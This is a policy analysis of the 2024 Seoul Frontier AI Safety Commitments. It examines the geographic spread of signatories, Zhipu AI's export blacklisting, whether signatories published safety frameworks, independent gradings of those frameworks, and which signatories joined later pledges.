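The British list has not changed since February 2025, but the ranking of developers has, most clearly in South Korea. Two South Korean companies, Motif Technologies and Upstage, have not signed the Seoul commitments. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Motif Technologies' Motif 3 a score of 47 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4 a score of 42. Kim (2026) reported in *AAII* that these were the highest scores for any models from outside the United States and China.

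By this measure, two non-signatories had overtaken all six signatories from outside those two countries: Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Motif's score was only four points below Meta's in July, though 13 below Anthropic's. These gaps are approximate because Artificial Analysis revises its index. Edaily reported doubts about how well such scores predict a model's performance on long practical tasks.

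Motif and Upstage were not obvious candidates when the British and South Korean governments were collecting signatories. Motif did not exist until early 2025. Upstage was already known for Solar, a model that did well on leaderboards for its size but had fewer than 11 billion parameters. The companies' absence from the list is therefore not evidence of their attitude to safety.

They have grown with help from a national programme that makes Korean companies compete for government-funded computing power. Kim said the programme's models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, compared with several trillion for the largest American ones. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government would provide more chips and data in 2027 to try to build a top-tier frontier model. If Motif or Upstage succeeds, South Korea, which helped to launch the commitments, will have a frontier developer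 that never signed them.

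## What did the mix of countries signify?

The first sixteen signatories came from six countries, a wider spread than for any earlier company pledge on frontier AI. This was good evidence that developers in very different places would accept the same written promises, but much weaker evidence of cooperation between rival powers, because fifteen of the sixteen companies came from the United States or countries with close security ties to it. The exception was China's Zhipu AI, which the American government put on an export blacklist less than eight months later.

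### The official reading

In the UK government's press release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it a "world first" that so many leading companies from different parts of the world had agreed to the same text, and said this set a precedent for global standards. Sunak was right that the range of countries was new. The companies behind the 2023 promises at the White House and Bletchley all came from North America and western Europe, and the Seoul commitments added companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

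The hosts had reasons to emphasise the signatories' geographic spread. According to CSIS, sceptics were still predicting in April that the summit would be a largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley. Yang (2024), in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, reported that fewer countries took part than at Bletchley and that OpenAI and Tesla did not send their chief executives. A list of companies from four regions gave the two governments something new to announce.

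A Chinese signatory was especially valuable to the organisers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that Sunak's team invited China to Bletchley, despite opposition from hawks in the Conservative Party, because it thought an agreement without China would mean far less. At Seoul, the Chinese government signed none of the agreements between governments and no Chinese company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, so Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory to any of the summit's agreements.

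Some outsiders shared the official view. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the law firm Freshfields called it "particularly significant" that both American and Chinese companies had taken part, since both countries have strong AI industries but regulate technology differently. It also noted that most of the government statements from Seoul came from a group of Western-allied democracies.

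Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, went further and said the commitments established that major AI companies around the world "agree on basic safety standards". That was too strong, because the companies had agreed that each should have a standard of its own choosing.

Yang's article in the state newspaper China Daily mentioned Zhipu's participation in only one sentence and quoted no Chinese official. This is only one article, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing regarded Zhipu's signature as a national commitment.

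### What the American companies gained

The American companies gave up the least, because three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already written the kind of safety framework that the commitments called for. The main gain for those three was that their competitors agreed to write one too. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the pledge as a step towards wider use of practices like those in its Preparedness Framework. Amazon's David Zapolsky saw it as the culmination of several years' work on global norms.

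The companies also wanted to avoid a different set of rules in every country. In a Reuters report on the summit, carried by The Hindu, analysts said AI firms were worried about how the rules of different jurisdictions would fit together. Meta's Nick Clegg looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". A single text signed by Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies helped a little, since governments could build on it instead of each starting afresh.

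The signatures of xAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM were more informative than those of the three pioneers, because none of the five had yet published a framework of this kind. But signing also suited the American government of the time, which had spent the previous year collecting similar promises. By the Paris summit Donald Trump was president, and Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how quickly political priorities had changed. A signature from May 2024 is poor evidence of what a company would do once the American government had stopped asking for such promises.

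### Zhipu between two governments

In May 2024 it was roughly accurate to call Zhipu a private start-up. Its large investors included Alibaba and Tencent, although a Beijing government fund had reportedly put money into it that March. Over the next year the state's share grew:

- In November 2024 the Beijing fund took a 1.49 per cent stake, and funds from the governments of Shenzhen and Hubei also invested, according to Shen, in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*.
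- In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including two Hangzhou groups, one of them owned by a district government. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) also lists investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu.
- By July 2025 state funds in Shanghai had joined them.

DIGITIMES put Zhipu's total fundraising at over 16 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. In June 2025 OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a company newsletter, reported more than $1.4 billion of state-backed investment in Zhipu. If both figures are right, state-backed investors supplied well over half the money. But the two sources may count mixed funds differently, and a shareholder with 1 or 2 per cent of a company doesn't control it.

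Zhipu probably gained more from signing than any American company did. It was the only Chinese signatory, listed beside OpenAI and Google, which was useful for a business that wanted foreign customers. According to OpenAI's newsletter, Zhipu was offering governments in South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa language models of their own, along with ready-made systems running on Huawei hardware. It was also promoting Chinese AI as "responsible, transparent and audit-ready".

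OpenAI was not a neutral observer, since it was selling governments a competing programme, OpenAI for Countries. Its newsletter describes Zhipu as part of the Chinese Communist Party's plan to lead the world in AI, but doesn't mention that both companies had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier.

The US Commerce Department had already added Zhipu and nine related companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. The list restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) says that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through their AI research, but gives no examples. Anyone supplying them with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default.

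Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* called Zhipu the first Chinese large-language-model company on the US Entity List. Zhipu was the first of the newer developers to be added, but Huawei, which also builds such models, had been on the list since 2019.

The Seoul commitments don't mention military use, so a company could keep all of them while working for an army. Zhipu's place on the US trade blacklist is therefore not evidence that it broke them. Zhipu said it had the core technology it needed and had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*.

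The listing made cooperation harder. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted this the day after the decision, which it linked to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. AI Frontiers discussed the same problem after a Beijing research institute joined the list that March. Non-commercial contact is still legal, but the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, which discourages people from trying. An engineer at Anthropic could freely read Zhipu's published research, but would probably want a lawyer's advice before running a joint safety test.

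American pressure on Zhipu did not keep other Chinese companies from signing. MiniMax and 01.AI signed three weeks after the United States added Zhipu to the Entity List. Signing also doesn't seem to have influenced which companies Washington restricts, since in June 2026 Zhipu was on the list despite having signed at Seoul, while DeepSeek had never signed and was not listed. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

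Zhipu's promises matter more now than they did in 2024, because its models are better. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in June that Zhipu was narrowing the gap with the leading American companies in models for cybersecurity. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that American limits on computing power outside China may delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, from November 2026 until 2027.

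### Two Emirati signatures

Five weeks before the Seoul announcement, G42 made a deal that tied it to the United States far more tightly than the commitments could. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. Both companies promised to comply with American and international laws on trade, security and responsible AI. They set out the details in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract between the companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

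American officials had worried that China could reach advanced American technology through G42. *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* (Middle East AI News) reports that in late 2023 the company announced it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and giving up its investments in China. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House liked the deal because it displaced Huawei.

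G42 had already sided with the United States in the technology contest by the time it signed at Seoul. Its signature added a region to the list but did little to bridge a political divide. Signing may have helped the company by giving another public assurance about safety while the US government was deciding how far to trust it. G42's promise to Microsoft is more serious than the Seoul commitments because it is legally binding.

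G42 is also close to its own government. Arab News' *Microsoft to invest $1.5bn in UAE-based AI firm G42* (2024) names G42's chairman as Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) highlights his oversight of the company in its opening sentence.

The Technology Innovation Institute is a different case because it belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and gives its models away. Signing put it alongside Google and OpenAI even though its newest model was small. The institute also agreed, at least on paper, that it might have to withhold a model. That is a bigger concession for the institute than for an organisation that only sells access, because the institute reaches users mainly by publishing its models.

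### The host and the next host

South Korea gained a place for its own companies in the main announcement of the summit it hosted. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said in the British press release that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone. The Korea Times reported that Samsung's chairman told the summit that reducing misuse and increasing benefits "must be a global conversation". These statements fitted the government's aims for the summit, and Samsung and Naver could both sign without going against official policy. Their signatures are better evidence of good relations with the host than of agreement across a political divide.

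Mistral was the only European signatory, and its home country, France, was about to host the next summit. The French government's interests were broader than safety. Officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics, and President Emmanuel Macron was talking about an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

Mistral's signature put a leading European developer on the list, but it did not make the commitments' deadline a priority for France. The companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in Paris, where the French organisers paid little attention to the commitments. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the main summit.

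### One clause in three countries

The signatories all accepted the same wording, but the parts about home governments apply differently from country to country. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a company should set its risk thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and align them with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. The table shows how this applies to three signatories.

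| | Anthropic | Zhipu AI | Technology Innovation Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | United States | China | United Arab Emirates |
| Relation to the state at signing | Private company | Private company with some state investment | Government research body |
| Did the home government sign the Seoul Declaration? | Yes | No | No |
| Did it sign the Seoul ministerial statement? | Yes | No | Yes |

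Under the clause, American officials could advise Anthropic on its thresholds but not veto them. Their advice could change with the government. When Anthropic signed, the Biden administration was encouraging companies to test for severe risks. Nine months later, Vance was in Paris arguing for faster development. The clause doesn't cover cases where a home government wants looser thresholds than the company does, but "input" is only advice, so Anthropic could keep a stricter limit.

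Zhipu has less freedom, regardless of the commitments. Before legally launching a model, a Chinese company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China and meet the regulator's standards, as the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. Those standards put political security first. When the China Media Project asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5 a question about democratisation in Taiwan, taken from a set linked to the standards, the model replied that there was no such thing.

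The Seoul commitments don't define "severe risks", so a company could set a threshold for political content and claim that it fitted the wording, though that would be far from what the British organisers had in mind. The clause would also permit Zhipu to run one set of tests for the regulator and a separate set for dangers such as biological weapons.

The Technology Innovation Institute has the opposite problem, because it is hardly separate from the government that is supposed to advise it. The institute belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and its home government is the federal government of the UAE, but the ruler of Abu Dhabi is also the UAE's president. The third part of the commitments treats governments as "external actors" to which a developer should be transparent. If the institute shares confidential test results with the Emirati authorities, no real outsider has seen them.

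One possible advantage of state ownership is that officials in Abu Dhabi could order the institute not to release a model they considered too dangerous, whereas the US government would need a legal power to do the same to Anthropic. The weakness is that other governments have no part in setting the threshold, even though people in their countries can download a model once the institute publishes it.

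The part about international agreements could have brought Anthropic, the institute and Zhipu closer together. In the ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit. If they had succeeded, Anthropic and the institute would have been expected to align their limits with those thresholds, but Zhipu would not, because China had not signed the statement. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds, so the difference had no practical effect.

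Older treaties offer more common ground. The United States, China and the UAE have all joined the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, and any threshold that allowed models to help make such weapons would be hard to reconcile with those treaties. But the treaties don't specify how much help from a model is too much.

The clause may well have made the mix of countries possible. It seems unlikely that a Chinese company would promise to take advice on its limits from the American or British government, or that an American company would promise to take it from the Chinese government. But the clause also means that each government mainly learns about its own companies. Anthropic should share sensitive details with American officials and Zhipu with Chinese ones, and neither has to tell the other's government anything. Both could choose to treat a foreign safety institute as a "trusted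 actor", but the text doesn't require it.

### Arguments for breadth

Supporters of the commitments hoped that a broad list of signatories would create a shared minimum. Singer argues that voluntary promises can't replace regulation but can set a minimum for the measures that companies take against the most serious risks. However, the companies never agreed on what that minimum should be. One developer might stop when a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, while another might stop only when it could help an expert design a new one. Both would have set a threshold, but the weaker one would limit how safe the public is.

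Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, recognised the problem on the day of the announcement. Zeng said in the British press release that thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that they would protect everyone and not just the developer's own country. The commitments do not require this. They do give companies a common outline for their frameworks, which helps outsiders find the differences and criticise the weakest limits, though a shared standard would help more.

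A second hope was that the list would open a channel between American and Chinese developers. Their governments had agreed on very little about AI. The one agreement Singer cites is the understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer suggested that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent.

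The commitments don't set up any meetings, joint tests or points of contact. Zhipu's place on the Entity List and OpenAI's description of the company as an arm of Chinese ambitions are signs of how little trust there was. Safety methods have spread between countries in other ways. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Lab, which never signed, tested models for many of the same risks as American and British researchers and used Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute. The lab could do this without a common pledge because the software was available.

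The remaining argument is that a promise covering all rival developers could remove their reason to release a dangerous model first. Without such a promise, a developer that holds back a dangerous model loses customers if a rival releases a similar one, and the public is no safer. RUSI's article warns that a race to the bottom between the leading AI nations is the most direct route to losing control of very advanced systems.

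For this to work, a company has to believe that its rivals have set similar limits and will respect them. The Seoul commitments give it little reason to believe either, because companies choose their own thresholds and nobody checks whether they stop when they reach them. The commitments did cover the main American rivals. In May 2024 the companies most likely to take business from OpenAI were Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and all of them signed. Since all four are American, this coverage didn't depend on including other countries. International breadth was supposed to help with Chinese competition, but most of the leading Chinese developers didn't sign, so an American company that worried about them had little more reassurance after the summit than before it.

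### Arguments against reading much into it

The most obvious objection is that Zhipu, a single Chinese start-up with no authority over its competitors, can't speak for China's industry. Singer called the absence of other Chinese companies a substantial limitation, because the commitments would be of limited use without support from one of the two most important countries for frontier AI.

More Chinese companies have made safety promises since then. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments in February 2025, and others joined the Chinese industry commitments. Singer calculated that most companies producing powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two pledges by January 2025. These signatures are good evidence against the view that Chinese developers refuse to make safety promises. They don't establish a shared standard, because the Chinese pledge sets no limit at which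 a company must stop.

Critics can also argue that the wording was vague enough for a company to sign without changing its plans. On this view, the list was broad because the promises were weak, and stricter terms would have produced a shorter, more American list.

That is probably true, but it doesn't make the choice a mistake. An organiser who wants companies from six countries has to use wording they will all accept, and can try to tighten it later. A spokesperson for the Pacific Basin Economic Council, a business group in Hong Kong, told China Daily that voluntary commitments were "an interim solution" in the absence of agreed international rules. The promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks stayed above the threshold could also become demanding. Whether it was worth collecting signatures that required little at first depends on whether companies and governments went on to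 do the harder work.

Many of the signatories had no frontier model, so the promise to halt a dangerous one required almost nothing of them in 2024. Counting them the same as OpenAI or Google exaggerates how much of the risk outside the United States the list covered.

Asking such companies early has some merit, because a developer with no dangerous model loses little by promising to stop at a limit, while one that has just spent billions on training has a strong reason to refuse. Zhipu is the best example, because it signed when its models were behind the leaders' and has since come much closer. But nobody could have known in 2024 which of the weaker companies would catch up. Moonshot, which was no further ahead than Zhipu at the time, later built one of the strongest Chinese models without having signed the commitments.

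## Did signatories from every region publish what they promised?

No. In December 2025, METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework. They were nine of the eleven American organisations, Canada's Cohere, one of the two from South Korea (Naver) and one of the two from the United Arab Emirates (G42). The three Chinese companies and France's Mistral had not published one. None of the eight signatories without a framework appears to have published one in the year since.

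The table gives the date of each framework's first version. The last column shows the score out of 100 that Stelling and colleagues gave the framework.

| Signatory | Country | Safety framework | First published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 34 |
| OpenAI | US | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 33 |
| Google | US | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024, before the summit | 20 |
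| Magic | US | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | 11 |
| Meta | US | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 21 |
| Microsoft | US | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | 18 |
| Amazon | US | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | 18 |
| xAI | US | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | 16 |
| Nvidia | US | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | 16 |
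| IBM | US | None (a summary of its AI governance) | | |
| Inflection AI | US | None | | |
| Cohere | Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | 8 |
| Naver | South Korea | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | 10 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None (a framework for AI on devices) | | |
| G42 | UAE | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | 24 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None | | |
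| Mistral AI | France | None | | |
| Zhipu AI | China | None | | |
| MiniMax | China | None | | |
| 01.AI | China | None | | |

### Before and after the deadline

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before the Seoul announcement, so those frameworks are not evidence that the pledge had any effect. Naver was the first company to publish one after signing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates Naver's framework to 2024. Magic also published one that year, but before it signed.

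Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published their first frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. This timing is the best evidence that the commitments changed what companies did, because it is hard to see why else five companies in three countries would have published within the same few weeks. European law would probably have made some of them write such a document eventually, but it didn't require one that month.

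xAI had only a draft in February, and the final version took until August. Nvidia joined three days before the summit and had published by the time METR compared the frameworks in March. METR's total was already twelve then, and it was still twelve in December. Once the deadline had passed, the companies that had missed it had no new date to work towards.

MiniMax and 01.AI still had no framework ten months after joining. Their late start doesn't explain this, because Nvidia joined on the same day and published one. MiniMax and 01.AI had both signed the Chinese industry commitments, which don't require a framework, and 01.AI had stopped training the largest models. Zhipu's failure to publish is harder to excuse, because it had the same nine months to do so as Meta and G42 and was still building large models.

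*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the problem isn't specific to Chinese companies, since eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish. But the failure rate was higher among Chinese signatories, at all three compared with five of the other seventeen. This is weak evidence about Chinese developers in general, given that it covers only three companies, one of them withdrawing from the competition to build large models.

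### Why counts differ

The total depends on which documents count and whether the base is all twenty signatories or the sixteen who signed in May 2024.

| Rule for counting | Of all twenty | Of the first sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 12 | 10 |
| METR's list plus the IBM and Samsung documents | 14 | 12 |
| METR's list in March 2025, without xAI's draft | 11 | 9 |
| Frameworks with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment, December 2025 | 6 | 6 |

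In March 2025 METR mentioned IBM and Samsung in a footnote as having published "similar documents" in response to the commitments, but left them out of its comparison. The reasons, according to METR's index, are that IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for managing severe risks, and that Samsung's document is about AI that runs on devices. Leaving them out seems right, since the signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks. But a reader who finds an "AI Safety Framework" on Samsung's website could reasonably think the company had kept its promise.

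Canada's only signatory, Cohere, published a framework, but it is a borderline case. It concentrates on risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models copying themselves, on the grounds that research on these dangers is still immature. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework and no conditions for halting development or deployment, and it was the only one of the twelve frameworks to lack all three.

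Naver and Nvidia also have no capability thresholds. This doesn't automatically break the pledge, which allows other kinds of threshold, but it makes it harder to tell when either company would act.

The strictest rule in the table changes the regional picture most. The six frameworks that pass it come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42. South Korea and Canada no longer count, and G42, an Emirati company, is the only one left from outside the United States.

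### What the documents were worth

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, had its Seoul Commitment Tracker online on the day the Paris summit opened and announced the results nine days later. It gave each of the first sixteen signatories a letter grade for the quality of its written policy and, where there was evidence, for how it had carried the policy out. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations got an F.

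The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. These included Mistral, as well as Meta and xAI, which had published something. METR counted ten publishers among the same sixteen, and since only six companies met the Midas Project's standard, at least four publishers must have fallen short of it. The group also thought the risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It gave the companies some credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

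The grades are one campaigning organisation's opinion, and another grader could easily move a company up or down. But the companies' texts clearly support the complaint about vagueness. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for either case.

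Stelling and colleagues used a more detailed method in their study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings:

- how the company identifies risks
- how it analyses them and sets limits
- what it does to reduce them
- who is responsible and who checks

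Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, published with the reasons for it and quotations from the framework. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

The median score was 18 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because the authors call their criteria aspirational and frontier AI is a young industry. But the scores were also low by the industry's own standards, since a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven would have scored 54 per cent.

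Some of the weakest results were on points central to the pledge. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. None had a process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't thought of. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several judged their models' risk relative to what competitors had already released, which could lower standards across the industry.

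Of the three frameworks from outside the United States, G42's came third, Naver's eleventh with 10 per cent, and Cohere's twelfth and last with 8 per cent. G42 did especially well on governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. However, SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the authors disclose in a footnote. They may have been scoring their own advice, so the result is weaker evidence of the framework's quality than an independent score would be.

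Because the study covers only the written frameworks, a company can score well and then ignore its own policy. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also scored above the limits for cyberattack abilities in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those limits from the final framework, which it published a month later.

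### What changed in 2026

The frameworks have changed much more than the list of organizations that publish them. Anthropic alone issued five new versions of its policy in 2026, according to METR's current index. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in which it promises to publish a description of how its models should behave.

Some changes made the frameworks weaker. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. The July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four were among the six companies whose frameworks had passed the strictest count above. The Seoul commitments allow a signatory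 to change its approach if it publicly explains why, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation.

Companies now also have legal reasons to publish. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Under that law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in American and European law. An up-to-date framework in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that a company still feels bound by its Seoul commitments.

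The first versions are better evidence because nearly all of them came before these legal duties. The final version of xAI's framework is less clear evidence because xAI published it in August 2025, the month the European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and had signed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice.

Zhipu and Mistral are the most important signatories that had not published a framework, because both still build large models. The Future of Life Institute recorded that both had signed the commitments but not published one, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

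Zhipu, unlike Mistral, completed the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, the reviewers still found that the company mostly deferred to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

Mistral may have written a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the EU code of practice. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that developers give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office under the code. There is no public confirmation that Mistral has done this, and submitting a framework confidentially would not fulfil a promise to publish one.

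The missing framework became more important in October 2026, when Mistral presented Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that the company described as one of the world's strongest for cybersecurity. The model scored 82 per cent on a test that involves reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it. Several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused to do the task. This ability is useful for both defending and attacking networks.

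Mistral planned to release the weights at the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities were testing a version with fewer restrictions. Such testing is one of the good practices in the Seoul commitments. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot know what result would have led Mistral to withhold the weights.

As of December 2026, Samsung, IBM, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute do not appear to have published a new framework, either for the Seoul commitments or to comply with a law. The same is true of Inflection and 01.AI, though they have less to cover in one because they have turned to other work.

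### Are signatories more careful than other developers?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most convenient test because it grades signatories and non-signatories on the same scale. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave each company a letter grade in each area they covered, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

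| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Published a framework? | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) | D |
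| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F (0.33) | F |

Two signatories, xAI and Mistral, failed overall, and so did DeepSeek, which never signed. Neither signing nor publishing a framework guarantees good practice. xAI had published a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and no evidence of a substantial safety team.

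The seven signatories scored higher on average than the two non-signatories, 1.45 to 0.67. But most of that gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had frameworks before anyone asked them to sign. Without those three, the signatories' average falls to 0.80. The closest comparison in the table is between two Chinese developers, Zhipu, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, and their scores differ by only 0.01.

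Even the small remaining gap can't be attributed to signing. The British and South Korean governments did not choose companies at random, and most of the first sixteen had already made safety promises elsewhere. A company that cares about safety is probably more likely both to sign a pledge and to do well in the index, so signatories would tend to score higher even if the pledge had no effect.

The sample is also too small and lopsided. It includes seven of the twenty signatories and leaves out Naver, G42 and Cohere. Both companies in the sample that didn't sign are Chinese, so we can't separate the effect of not signing from the effect of working in China. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules to make the comparison fairer, but concluded that the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected those rules and not the companies' own leadership on safety.

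The index is also partly circular, because signing the Seoul commitments is one of its 37 indicators and safety frameworks are one of its six areas. A signatory that publishes a framework therefore gets credit for it, whether or not its models are any safer.

The lower grades also vary considerably. In December 2025 xAI scored 1.17 and DeepSeek 1.02, both well above their July scores. Some of the change may be due to the index, which had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Small differences near the bottom of the table shouldn't be given much weight.

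The index relies mainly on what companies disclose. Asked about progress on their frameworks, Anthropic and Meta said they had put most of their safeguards into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the work was still in progress. The institute can't verify those answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel with other priorities might have graded more generously, especially on existential safety, where six of the nine companies got an F.

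Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download the weights and add the safety controls they need, and Mistral argued that this is better than letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection is reasonable for parts of the index, such as the grades for protecting safeguards from later retraining, but it doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework. Meta, Nvidia and G42 had also released models for anyone to download, and all three published frameworks.

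## Have later pledges drawn the same spread of companies?

No. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories have taken part in at least one of four later voluntary pledges, and all eleven come from the United States, Canada or France. None of the seven signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates is known to have taken part in any.

The four later pledges are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025), the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (February 2026), the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) and the Dumfries House Principles (December 2026).

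In the table, "not named" is weaker evidence than "no". Press reports name nine companies behind the New Delhi commitments but don't present the list as complete. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Dumfries House Principles have no list of signatories, so their column shows which companies helped to develop them.

| Seoul signatory | Country | EU code | New Delhi | White House 2026 | Dumfries House |
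|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Yes | Not named | No | Took part |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
| IBM | US | Yes | Not named | No | Not named |
| Inflection AI | US | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| Meta | US | Refused | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | No | Took part |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took part |
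| xAI | US | Safety chapter only | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Magic | US | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | US | No | Not named | Yes | Took part |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | Not named | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Not named | No | Not named |
| Naver | South Korea | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | No | Not named | No | Not named |
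| G42 | UAE | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | China | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| MiniMax | China | No | Not named | No | Not named |
| 01.AI | China | No | Not named | No | Not named |

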